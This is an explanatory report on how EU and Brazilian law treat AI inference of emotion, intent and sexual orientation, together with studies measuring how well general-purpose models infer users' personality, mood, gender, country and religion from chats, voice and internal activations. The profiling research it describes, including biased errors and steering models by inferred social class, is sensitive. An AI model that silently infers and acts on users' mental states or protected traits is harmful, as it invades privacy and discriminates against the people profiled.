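# How the law treats AI that infers emotion, intent and sexual orientation, and whether general-purpose models are covered

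## How a legal rule catches an inference about a person's mind

Software can guess what people feel, intend, believe and desire from a face, a voice, a purchase history or a few paragraphs of typing. Each guess is an inference, meaning a conclusion about a person drawn from other data, whether or not it is correct. Three broad laws bear on these inferences: the European Union's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Brazil's data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD). None of them has a rule for inferences about the mind as such. They cover some and not others, on grounds that can look arbitrary to the person the inference is about.

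Suppose an employer in an EU country interviews a job applicant by phone. Software then gives the employer a score that labels the applicant emotionally unstable, and the employer hires someone else. In one version of the case, the software analyzes the recording, so pitch, pace and hesitation can all affect the score. In the other, it analyzes only a written transcript of the call. Everything else is the same in both versions, including the score, its error rate, the manager who reads it and how long the company keeps it on file.

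This comparison adapts one in Horiuchi's *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) between neural signals from a wearable device and a job applicant's writing and old online posts. Horiuchi favors a single rule for both and points out that, either way, someone who controls access to a job holds a label that passes for evidence about the applicant's mind. Yet the law may treat the two cases differently, and how it applies is even harder to determine if the software is a general-purpose model not built for the task.

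### What a rule can rest on

Legislators who want to regulate that label must tie the rule to at least one of five features of the case: the input, the attribute the system infers, the system's purpose, the setting, and the party responsible. Most rules combine several. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has four conditions, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), and a practice that fails any one of them falls outside the ban.

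The AI Act can treat a recording and its transcript differently because its definition of an emotion recognition system depends on the input. The definition covers systems whose purpose is to identify or infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of the Act's definitions, defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which can include the sound of a voice. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act's ban covers a program that infers emotion from how a person types, such as by timing keystrokes, but not one that judges the tone of an article from its text.

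The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, because it also requires that the data allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. A recording can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The GDPR can still apply to that recording, because it covers any information about an identifiable person, including transcripts.

A rule can also depend on what the system concludes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the AI Act with the latest changes marked. The Act has one ban for emotions and another for a closed list of characteristics: race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. Health, age and gender are not on that list. The applicant's score is hard to classify, because anger is plainly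 an emotion but "emotionally unstable" sounds more like a judgment about personality. The Commission wants the word "emotion" read broadly, and warns companies against avoiding the ban by reporting an angry "attitude" instead. That reading covers moods, but it is less clear whether it covers temperament.

A rule can also depend on a system's intended purpose, which the AI Act defines as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers therefore have considerable influence over which rules apply to their products. Lawmakers can also write rules that don't depend on purpose. The ban on social scoring depends on whether people are later treated detrimentally, in a way that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context. When the EU banned AI that makes non-consensual intimate images, in an amendment of July 2026, it covered systems built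 for that purpose and also systems where such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The same amendment did not change the purpose wording in the definition of emotion recognition.

The setting alone can decide whether a use is banned. The Commission reads the ban on emotion inference as prohibiting a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers' anger. The ban covers workplaces and education institutions because workers and students are in a weak position to object. The Commission counts job applicants as part of the workplace, although the article does not mention them.

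The last trigger is a party who owes the duty, which might be the company that built the software, the employer who ran it, or both. The AI Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use, so someone who feeds a friend's messages into a chatbot to find out whether the friend is angry has no duties under it as a user.

### The three laws

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is product law. It regulates AI systems when companies or public bodies put them on the EU market, put them into service or use them, and it has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk: nine banned practices; high-risk systems, which are lawful but carry duties such as documentation and human oversight; systems that need only a notice; and everything else. The Act binds the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them,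 including those outside the EU if someone uses the system's output inside it. National market surveillance authorities do much of the enforcement, and fines for a banned practice run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Supervision of chatbots is often different. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the provider of a system built on a general-purpose model when that provider developed both, with exceptions for critical infrastructure and the courts, among others. The bans on inferring emotions and sensitive traits have applied since 2 February 2025, but the duties for high-risk emotion recognition start only on 2 December 2027. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement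 of them.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) regulates information about people, whatever technology handles it. *Article 4* defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition mentions "mental" identity only as one of the things that can make a person identifiable, so it gives no special protection to facts about the mind. Any such protection comes from the list of special categories in Article 9, which includes health, beliefs and sexual orientation. The GDPR binds whoever decides why and how to process the data, and anyone who processes it for them. It covers organisations established in the EU, and those outside it that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It has applied since 25 May 2018, and each member state has a data protection authority to enforce it. The AI Act leaves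 the GDPR unaffected, so an employer's use of an AI score can avoid every ban in the AI Act and still break data-protection law.

Brazil's law closely resembles the GDPR. The Presidência da República's *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2018) governs the processing of personal data by individuals, companies and public bodies, with the stated aim of protecting freedom, privacy and the free development of personality. Its definition of processing, in the copy published by TRE-PI (2018), an electoral court in the state of Piauí, covers producing, classifying and evaluating information as well as collecting it. An inference is information that a system produces about someone, so producing one counts as processing. The law binds controllers and processors, which it calls "operators", and the national data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces it. Most of the law took effect in September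 2020, and the penalties followed in August 2021.

### Models, systems and who answers for them

The AI Act separates a model from the systems that companies build on it. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many products. An AI system is the product itself, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. The distinction matters for inferences about people because the definition of emotion recognition and the bans in Article 5 all concern systems. A model with no product around it falls under a different part of the Act. A general-purpose system, such as an all-round chatbot, can fall under the bans. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission's guidelines apply them to any AI system, whether its purpose is specific or general.

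"Frontier model", the usual name for the most capable current models, has no legal meaning in any of the three laws. The closest term is the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

The provider is the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional capacity. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The manager who reads the score is neither, since the Commission does not count individual employees who act under the organisation's control. An employer that builds its own scoring tool is both provider and deployer. In the Commission's view, an employer who infers workers' emotions breaks the ban even if the provider's terms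 of use forbid doing so.

Data-protection law divides the same parties differently, into controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, who act on a controller's behalf. An employer that orders scores on its applicants will usually be the controller. The software company may be only a processor, but if it keeps the recordings to improve its own product, it is deciding for itself how to use them and becomes a controller for that use. A "provider" is therefore not necessarily a "processor", and each party's duties have to be worked out separately under each law.

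The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, health, reliability or preferences, and the AI Act uses the same definition. The definition does not require the data to be biometric.

Much of what lawyers say about the AI Act comes from non-binding documents. A regulation's articles are binding, but its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, only help courts interpret them and create no duties themselves. European Commission guidelines rank below the recitals. The Commission states that its guidelines are non-binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. This matters in the hiring case because the article that bans emotion inference at work covers AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" and never mentions biometric data. The Commission interprets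 the ban as limited to inferences from biometric data, for consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. That interpretation is reasonable, and authorities will probably follow it, but an applicant whose score came from a transcript could ask a court to apply the article as written.

### Emotion, intent and sexual orientation

Suppose the software had labelled the applicant "angry", "planning to quit within a year" or "probably gay". It could draw all three labels from the same recording, but different rules would apply to each.

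Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18* reproduces the AI Act's examples of emotions, which include happiness, shame, contempt and amusement. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that detects a driver falling asleep is not recognising an emotion. Nor is a system that only detects a smile, unless it infers that the person is happy.

Intent is what a person means to do. Later events can sometimes show whether an inference about intent was right, as when the employee does or doesn't quit, although people also change their minds. The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers "emotions or intentions", but all eleven examples in Recital 18 are emotions, so the reader has to work out what an intention is. Neither the GDPR's list of special categories nor Brazil's list of sensitive data includes emotion or intent.

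Sexual orientation is a trait, not a passing state of mind, but lawmakers group it with inferences about inner life. The AI Act lists it beside political opinions and religious beliefs, which people may also keep private and be punished for. The GDPR protects both sex life and sexual orientation by name. The Brazilian list, reprinted by Cremeb (2021), the medical council of the state of Bahia, names health and sex life but not orientation. It is open to interpretation whether "sex life" covers orientation, a question the EU's lawmakers avoided by naming both.

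### A wrong inference still counts

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose and input, with no threshold for accuracy, so a vendor can't escape the ban by proving that its product doesn't work. Recital 44, which the Commission quotes in its guidelines, lists the "limited reliability" of emotion inference among the reasons for regulating it. The recital states that the expression of emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within a single person.

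Data-protection law also covers false information about a person. The GDPR and the LGPD both give people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and that right would be meaningless if personal data had to be accurate.

Horiuchi's proposed rule would apply without proof that the inference is true. Horiuchi also cautions against calling such outputs "mental data", because the term treats a guess as a fact about someone's mind, and an institution that uses it may start to believe the guess. The applicant in the hiring case may be calm, but the employer has acted on a number that indicates otherwise.

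## What general-purpose models infer about people, and how accurately

A manager may be able to get a score like the one in the phone interview without specialist hiring software, by pasting the transcript into an ordinary chatbot and asking how emotionally stable the speaker seems. General-purpose models can answer such questions although nobody built them for it, and researchers have measured how accurate the answers are.

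### How predicting text produces guesses about people

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. What people write depends partly on who they are, what they want and how they feel, so a model predicts better if it picks up on those things. For example, an angry complaint to an airline continues differently from an amused one. The model can learn this difference without anyone labeling the complaints, because it learns from the words that follow.

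Developers then usually train the model on human ratings of its answers. Raters tend to prefer answers that fit what the user wanted, so this stage rewards good guesses about a user's aims. For example, a useful chatbot treats "can you fix this paragraph?" as a request for an edit rather than a yes-or-no question.

Models can also use context that older software ignored. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with programs that counted words. Someone who writes that they keep doing things they ought to enjoy but get nothing out of them any more has described a loss of pleasure without naming it, while a program that counts words would mostly detect "enjoy".

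Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Refashioning Emotion Recognition Modelling*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Bing Chat on seven collections of text in two languages, and found that chatbots could already match or beat models built specifically to recognise emotion. The collections included film reviews and dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, where the correct answer was whatever label human readers had given. A high score on such a test shows that the model agrees with other readers, but doesn't show what the writer felt.

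### Requested, volunteered and unstated inferences

A user can ask for an inference directly, as the manager does. A chatbot can also volunteer one, for instance by starting its reply to a question about a late refund with "I can see you're frustrated". An inference about the user can also shape an answer without appearing in it, so someone who writes like a teenager may get simpler explanations and different book recommendations without knowing why. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference from chats as both central to personalisation and a growing privacy risk.

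The accuracy figures for text, voice and images below come from models explicitly asked to make inferences, and everyday chat may give a model less evidence. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews a study that varied how a chatbot interacted with users. Its personality estimates were best when the conversation was set up as an assessment, with correlations of about .44 to .45, and worst when the chatbot acted as a plain assistant. A model also can't infer much about personality from how talkative a user is. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), users' personality did not reliably predict how much they wrote, how many questions they asked or how long they stayed.

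### Personal details from chat histories

Ordinary chat is useful as evidence because there is so much of it. Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected 1.24 million messages for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, taken from the complete ChatGPT histories of paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the messages contained personal information. Of those, roughly one in nine touched on the user's mood, personality or mental state, and only about one in 900 mentioned sexual orientation.

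To find out what a model could infer without being told, they removed messages in which users declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then gave each of 1,057 users' remaining messages to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and asked it for the person's age bracket, gender and country. The table gives the results as weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both false labels and missed people.

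| Inferred | Llama 3.3 | Classifier trained on features of the chats | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

When the model identified gender or country correctly, the first 5% of a history was typically enough. For age, Llama was hardly better than the much simpler classifier. The country result is also less impressive because Brazilians were mostly identifiable by their use of Portuguese, and the paper is inconsistent on whether the filtering removed place names. If it didn't, the model read some of the answers directly from the text instead of inferring them.

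The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Of the 124 times it placed someone outside the four countries, it named the United States or Britain 113 times. In its written explanations, it cited technical topics as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. A model's account of its own reasoning can be unreliable, but these explanations are consistent with its errors.

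This study's results on religion and politics, which the law protects more strongly, are harder to judge. In a subgroup of 212 Indian users, Llama scored 0.71 on religion from chats and 0.83 from YouTube searches. But about four-fifths of Indians are Hindu, so in a sample that mirrored the country, answering "Hindu" every time would also score about 0.71. The score for voting preference was 0.52 from chats, which is poor but higher than from any of the search or viewing histories.

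### Personality and mood from words

Most personality research uses the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and unstable moods, is the closest match to the "emotionally unstable" label in the hiring case. Researchers usually correlate a model's scores with people's own answers to a questionnaire. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

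*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) set the pattern for later studies. It gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates of each of 1,000 Facebook users and asked the models to rate each user from 1 to 5 on each trait. The ratings correlated with self-reports at .29 on average, and at .22 to .33 for individual traits. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .29 means that the model puts two randomly chosen people in the right order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models trained specifically for the task had reached about .37. Ratings by the users' friends correlated with self-reports at .30, about the same as the GPT models' ratings, but were available for only 68 people.

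Newer models have not reliably improved on this. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three models on transcripts of interviews about stressful experiences. No model's scores had a correlation above .27 with people's questionnaire results on any item or trait. Repeated runs produced almost the same scores, so an employer who tested such a tool by running it twice would learn that it was consistent, but not whether it was accurate.

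Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 mini on the same 518 interviews. Simply asking it for scores produced a correlation of .158 at best. They then trained another model, GPT-4.1 mini, on four-fifths of the interviews together with the speakers' questionnaire scores, and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, it reached .718 for conscientiousness, enough to order two people correctly about three times in four. That result may be inflated, because the interviews came from firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients, students and others who had answered different questions, and a trained model could gain from recognising which group a speaker belonged to. Still, the gap suggests that transcripts contain more information about personality than a chatbot extracts when simply asked for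 scores. A company that trains a model this way also gives it a specific purpose, which matters under the AI Act.

Diaries give much better results than interviews. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had seven commercial models score people's video diaries and recorded streams of thought. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, friends' ratings did in earlier research, and averaging the models worked best. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, which announced the result from just over 160 people, suggested that AI might understand you better than your family does. But the study did not directly compare the models with these participants' families or friends.

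Ringwald and colleagues used diaries from the same project to study mental health, and their results are the most relevant to mood. For about two weeks, 108 people talked for a minute a day about the most significant event of their day. Six models scored the transcripts, without the audio, for signs of psychological problems, and the average correlation with self-reports was .42. The models did best on negative emotion, where their scores correlated at .61 with people's general level and at .43 with day-to-day changes. But participants had been told to describe how they had felt, which job applicants seldom do.

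That probably explains part of the difference from the interviews. Ringwald and colleagues also averaged scores from six large models over about 15 diary entries per person, whereas the interview study relied on one small model and a ten-question personality test. *From direct scoring to cue integration* argues that diaries, posts and interviews are not interchangeable, because they invite people to say different things about themselves. It also warns that scores can be badly off even when the correlation looks respectable. In the Facebook study, for example, both GPT models overestimated neuroticism. An employer with a fixed cut-off for "emotionally unstable" would have rejected too many people even if the models had ranked everyone perfectly.

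*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes earlier work in which ChatGPT-4 inferred traits from written text with correlations of about .25 to .40. In that work, the model's confidence scores bore little relation to its accuracy.

### Emotion from a voice

A recording of speech contains pitch, pace and hesitation as well as words. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used 7,939 questions to test whether models that accept audio use these cues. In one part, speakers, mostly actors, read bland sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in an angry, happy or frightened tone, so that only the voice carried the emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models tested, chose the right emotion 34.9% of the time, against 12.5% for random guessing. On laughs, sighs and breathing without words, it was right 15.7% of the time, while always picking the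 most common answer would have scored 32.6%.

This is likely because developers make most audio models by adapting text models, which already rely on words. *AHELM* (2025) offers similar evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in its emotion test, but second to fourth place included simple systems that transcribed the speech and gave the text to a chatbot, so the words evidently contained most of the information the test required.

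In tests from 2026, these models still scored well below people. On *EmoS* (2026), a broader test of emotional intelligence in spoken conversation, humans averaged 84.8, GPT-4o Audio scored 54.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.6. Random answers would score 26.4. In *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), Gemini Audio failed to fit its reply to the situation in 67 of 190 tests, and 43.3% of those failures came from missing cues in the user's voice. Developers have since replaced the models in all of these tests, and the newer models may well pick up more from a speaker's voice.

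The law may treat the two versions of the hiring case, a recording and a transcript, very differently. Yet given these results, a 2025 model that received the recording would have relied largely on what the transcript also contained. Someone who wanted to know whether such a system inferred emotion from the voice would have to test it, because they couldn't tell from the file type alone.

### Faces, photographs and the problem of context

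Models that accept images can also infer things from them. *Position* (2025), a critique of privacy research on language models, cites work in which models inferred locations from ordinary-looking photographs. A street sign or a type of roof is real evidence of a place, but it is much more disputed whether a face is comparable evidence of a feeling or of sexual orientation.

The best-known objection comes from a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. In Horiuchi's summary, facial movements sometimes accompany emotions, but the evidence doesn't support treating a given expression as a reliable, specific and context-independent sign of one. A scowl isn't a reliable sign of anger because many angry people don't scowl, and it isn't specific to anger because people also scowl when reading small print. The meaning of an expression also depends on context, as with tears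 at a wedding or a funeral, and culture adds further variation.

Software that analyses only a face cannot avoid this problem. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) examines an art installation in which a film changes its plot in response to a visitor's expression, recorded by a webcam. The original data included too little information about race and age to check whether the system worked equally well for everyone. The researchers rebuilt the system with better data and made it more accurate and fairer. But accuracy here means agreement with the labels on a set of pictures, and such labels typically record what a face looks like to someone else, so Barrett's objection applies to them too.

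A general-purpose model can use context as well as the face. It can detect that the scowling man is holding a tax form, and it may also have the text he typed a minute earlier. This weakens the objection, because the model no longer has to assume that a scowl means the same thing in every context. Horiuchi cites a similar argument about brain scans: activity in one region doesn't prove that a person is having a particular kind of thought, but it can shift the odds if we know how likely that thought was beforehand. When a model interprets a face, context can supply that prior likelihood.

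Extra clues help only if the model combines them sensibly, and the voice test by Chen, Guo and colleagues suggests that models don't always do so. When they added the transcript of the bland sentences to the audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.9% to 41.7%, but Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, apparently because it gave the neutral words too much weight relative to the tone of voice.

A model can also rely too heavily on context. If it calls a man at a funeral sad, it may be inferring that from the setting rather than from his face. The guess will usually be right, but it will be wrong about a nephew who is relieved, and whose face might have shown it. The model made a similar mistake with the chat histories when it identified women who wrote about software as men. More context can therefore raise average accuracy while making the guess depend less on the individual.

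### Estimates inside the model

When a model infers something about a user without stating it, there is no text to grade, so researchers have to look inside the model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did this with Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open chatbot from Meta. As the model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a list of 5,120 numbers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on those numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the user is over 64.

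Real conversations with reliable labels were hard to find, so researchers had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified these attributes correctly 94% to 98% of the time.

They then changed the numbers to see whether the answers would change. Training a probe gives a direction in the space of those 5,120 numbers, such as from lower to higher social class. The researchers added a multiple of that direction to the model's internal numbers in ten of its layers while it wrote its reply. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's class to low, it replied that there were no direct flights. They tried 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 matched the altered answers to the right kind of user at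 least 93% of the time.

The probes' accuracy doesn't establish that the model represents its user and uses that representation. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained an ordinary text classifier on short word sequences from the same conversations, with no access to the model's internals, and it scored 92% to 98%. The role-players had written the attribute into their lines, so a probe could have found it in anything that preserved the wording. Garg concludes that the probe scores neither show that the model represents the user's attributes nor rule it out.

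Probes can outperform text-only classifiers when the wording contains no clues to the answer. Garg also re-examined work on whether models represent the truth of a statement. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers distinguished true from false translations between Spanish and English 97% of the time, while a text-only classifier performed at chance. Garg's analysis includes no comparable test for models' estimates of the user.

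The Hawaii experiment is stronger evidence, because it shows that changing certain internal numbers can change what the model tells a user. But the effect of large, deliberate changes doesn't prove that those numbers affect answers in the same way when nobody alters them. The changes might also make the model write in a way associated with poorer people, without involving anything like a belief about the user. The experiment covered four demographic attributes in a model from 2023 and didn't test emotions or intentions. Whether data-protection law covers such internal numbers is a separate question.

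Chen, Wu and colleagues also built a dashboard that displays the estimates during a chat and lets the user correct them. Many of the 19 people who tried it appreciated seeing the estimates, and some used it to expose biased answers. Asking the chatbot is a poor substitute for the dashboard, because it may refuse to answer, as an appendix to the study records it doing when the researchers asked it to guess a user's gender or class. Even when the chatbot refuses, the same clues can still affect which flights it mentions.

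## Emotion under the EU AI Act: what is banned, what is high-risk, what needs a notice

The AI Act's rules on inferring emotions depend mainly on what kind of data the software uses and where it is used. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for some medical and safety uses. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, and whoever runs the system must tell the people exposed to it. Most of these rules don't apply to software that falls outside the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system.

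### What counts as an emotion

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. That purpose requirement fits a product sold to analyse voices better than it fits a general chatbot. The definition also covers intentions, which are harder to define than emotions.

The Act covers both identifying and inferring emotions, so the distinction matters little. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices describe identifying as matching a face or voice against an emotion already programmed into the system. Inferring, which nearly all current software does, means deducing the emotion, for example with a model that has learned from data how to detect it.

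The Act distinguishes detecting an expression from inferring an emotion. Recital 18 excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements" from emotion recognition, and the Commission's examples include frowns, hand movements, whispering and a raised voice. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. Watching the video is enough to check for a smile, but not for happiness. Software that detects no smile and reports that a shop assistant is unhappy with customers is inferring emotion from a face, which Barrett's review of the evidence found unreliable.

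This leaves a workaround, in which the software counts smiles and a manager infers emotions from the count. The recital partly rules this out, because expressions count again if they "are used for identifying or inferring emotions", and that phrase doesn't require the software to do the inferring. An employer who treats a smile count as a measure of cheerfulness is therefore taking a risk. But the definition still depends on the AI system's purpose, and a vendor could argue that its product only counts smiles.

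The recital's only stated reason for excluding pain and fatigue is that they are physical states, but its example is software that detects tired pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. EU law already requires drowsiness warnings in new cars, so treating those warnings as emotion recognition would have been strange. A driver's closing eyelids are also close to being drowsiness itself, whereas a scowl is at best a clue to anger.

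The exclusion depends on which state a system measures, not why. An employer who measured warehouse workers' tiredness to decide whom to dismiss would not be using emotion recognition, but the Act's rules on AI for managing workers and the GDPR's rules on health data could still apply.

Boredom, stress and attention are harder to classify. The European Commission treats measuring employees' boredom or anxiety, or students' interest and attention, as emotion recognition. But its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that detect a driver losing focus from the definition. The Commission has drowsiness and sudden illness in mind, though a bored driver can presumably look much like a sleepy one on camera.

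The Commission's position in 2025 was that detecting whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but that the Act bans software for detecting burnout or depression at work. Since depression is an illness, the two statements are consistent only if such software works by inferring low mood from a voice or a face. The Commission probably means this, though it doesn't explain.

The definition covers only the emotions of natural persons, which matters for systems that monitor crowds. In 2025 the Commission took the view that a system measuring the general noise and mood at a venue does not infer any particular person's emotions. A microphone that only measures how loud the crowd is would therefore fall outside the definition. The draft classifies a concert system as emotion recognition because it screens individual faces, voices and movements to judge whether part of the audience is turning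 aggressive. A camera that counts angry faces would be covered for the same reason.

### Typing rhythm and typed words

Article 3(34) defines biometric data as data produced by "specific technical processing" of a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics. It gives two examples, facial images and fingerprints, but the Commission's list is much longer. That list includes relatively fixed features, such as the iris, hand veins and body odour, and repeated actions, such as walking, signing, speaking and typing. It also includes heartbeats and electrical activity in the brain.

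Typing rhythm counts as biometric data because it records how someone's hands move. The typed words don't, because their meaning is not a feature of the body, and the same person could have dictated them or written them on paper. Suppose an employee types "fine, I'll do it", and two programs report to the manager that the employee is angry. Only the program that detects harder, faster keystrokes than usual is using biometric data, not the one that infers resentment from the word "fine".

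The Commission's example of text analysis is software that infers emotion to define the style or tone of an article, which is closer to describing the text than its author. Scoring a job applicant from a transcript is a different activity. But the Commission also says in general terms that the ban does not cover emotion inference without biometric data, so on its reading the ban does not cover the transcript score either.

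The 2026 draft adds stylometry to the example. Stylometry is the statistical analysis of writing habits, such as sentence length and the frequency of common words. This addition is harder to defend, because stylometry can help identify an anonymous author and a writing habit is a behavioural characteristic in the ordinary sense of the words. The Commission describes behavioural biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills, which would exclude word choice, but Article 3(34) contains no such limit.

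The better view is that a transcript of someone's speech isn't biometric data, because it keeps what the person said and discards how they said it. A very literal reader could disagree, since a program makes the transcript by processing the person's voice. Some transcription software also adds notes for sighs, laughter and long pauses. If a score depends on those notes, it depends partly on features of the voice, so an employer who relies on the text exemption needs to know whether the transcript includes them.

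Neither the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system nor the Commission's guidance settles how much a voice must contribute before a system infers emotion "on the basis of" biometric data. Audio models tested in 2025 relied heavily on the words even when they received a recording. A vendor might argue that such a model falls outside the definition because it would have given the same answer from a transcript. A supervisor could reply that the product takes in a voice and reports an emotion, and that the vendor sells it for that purpose.

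### The word missing from the ban

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) uses neither the defined term "emotion recognition system" nor the word "biometric", so it would not be limited to biometric data if courts read it literally. The European Commission acknowledges this difference in wording in paragraphs 244 and 245 of its 2025 guidelines, but interprets the ban as covering only biometric data, for consistency with the Act's other emotion rules.

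There is a good case for that reading, because the Act's high-risk and notice rules cover only biometric systems. If the ban also covered text, an employer could not lawfully use AI to detect anger in its employees' emails, while a shop that did the same with its customers' emails would not owe them a notice under the emotion rules. Lawmakers can go from no rule to a total ban, but that would be odd in a law with graded levels of risk.

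Recital 44 also supports the Commission's reading. It describes the systems that may discriminate and intrude as ones that infer emotions "on the basis of their biometric data". A recital can't add a condition to an article, but a court can use it to choose between two readings of the article.

The practical consequences support the same conclusion. A ban on inferring emotion from text could cover software that sorts comments in a staff survey, or an office chatbot that tells an employee they seem frustrated. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, so a court may hesitate to extend the ban to ordinary office software because of a missing word.

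The first argument against reading the emotion ban in Article 5(1)(f) as limited to biometric data comes from the next item in the list. Article 5(1)(g), the ban on inferring traits such as sexual orientation, applies to "biometric categorisation systems" and repeats that the categorising must be "based on their biometric data". Lawmakers evidently knew how to limit a ban to biometrics, but they didn't write that limit into the emotion ban.

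The purpose of the ban may also extend beyond biometrics. One reason Recital 44 gives for the ban is the imbalance of power at work and in education. An applicant rejected because of a transcript is in as weak a position as one rejected because of a recording. Chatbots that scored personality from interview transcripts also performed poorly.

The Commission's interpretation is also inconsistent. It protects workers and students by reading "workplace", "education institutions" and "emotions" broadly and the exceptions narrowly, but it reduces that protection by reading the input narrowly. It also imports the word "intentions" from the definition, although the ban mentions only emotions. In a passage on customers, it refers to emotion recognition systems "whether based on biometric data or not", although by its own account such systems must be based on biometric data.

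The drafting history helps explain the mismatch. The European Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023 already contained the ban's key phrase, AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person", and would also have applied the ban to law enforcement and border management. It separately defined emotion recognition as covering "emotions, thoughts, states of mind or intentions of individuals or groups", inferred from biometric data or from other bodily and behavioural signals. The ban's wording predates the final definition, so the mismatch looks more like a leftover from negotiations than a decision to cover text. This isn't proof, because Parliament's text also defined emotion recognition and didn't use that term in the ban.

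Parliament's definition would have settled several of the problems above. It covered states of mind, which plainly include boredom and stress, and the label "emotionally unstable" would have been easier to include. It also covered groups, such as the concert crowd. But it would not have helped the applicant with the transcript, because it still required data from the body or from behaviour.

The Commission's reading seems likely to survive in court, mainly because of Recital 44 and the gap between the ban and the other rules. At least one national enforcer of the emotion ban, Denmark's digital agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, already follows it. The agency's one-page summary, *Forbudt brug af AI*, presents biometric data as a condition of the ban, not as one possible interpretation. The reason it gives for the ban, that AI can't reliably work out people's emotions from data, is broader than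 that condition.

The EU's Platform Work Directive contains a similar rule without the biometric limit. It forbids companies such as delivery apps from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether the data come from a voice or a text message. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Couriers may therefore have protection that office workers lack against software that scores their messages for anger.

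### Where the ban applies

The ban covers both selling and using a system for these purposes, so it binds vendors as well as employers and schools. The Commission interprets "workplace" as any physical or virtual place where people carry out tasks for an employer or another organisation, including shops, stadiums, cars and video calls. Under its interpretation, the ban also protects contractors, trainees, volunteers, people in a probationary period and job applicants.

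The ban applies even when an employer has good intentions. One of the Commission's examples is software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls, which a company might buy to prevent conflicts. The Act bans this software if it works from voices and faces.

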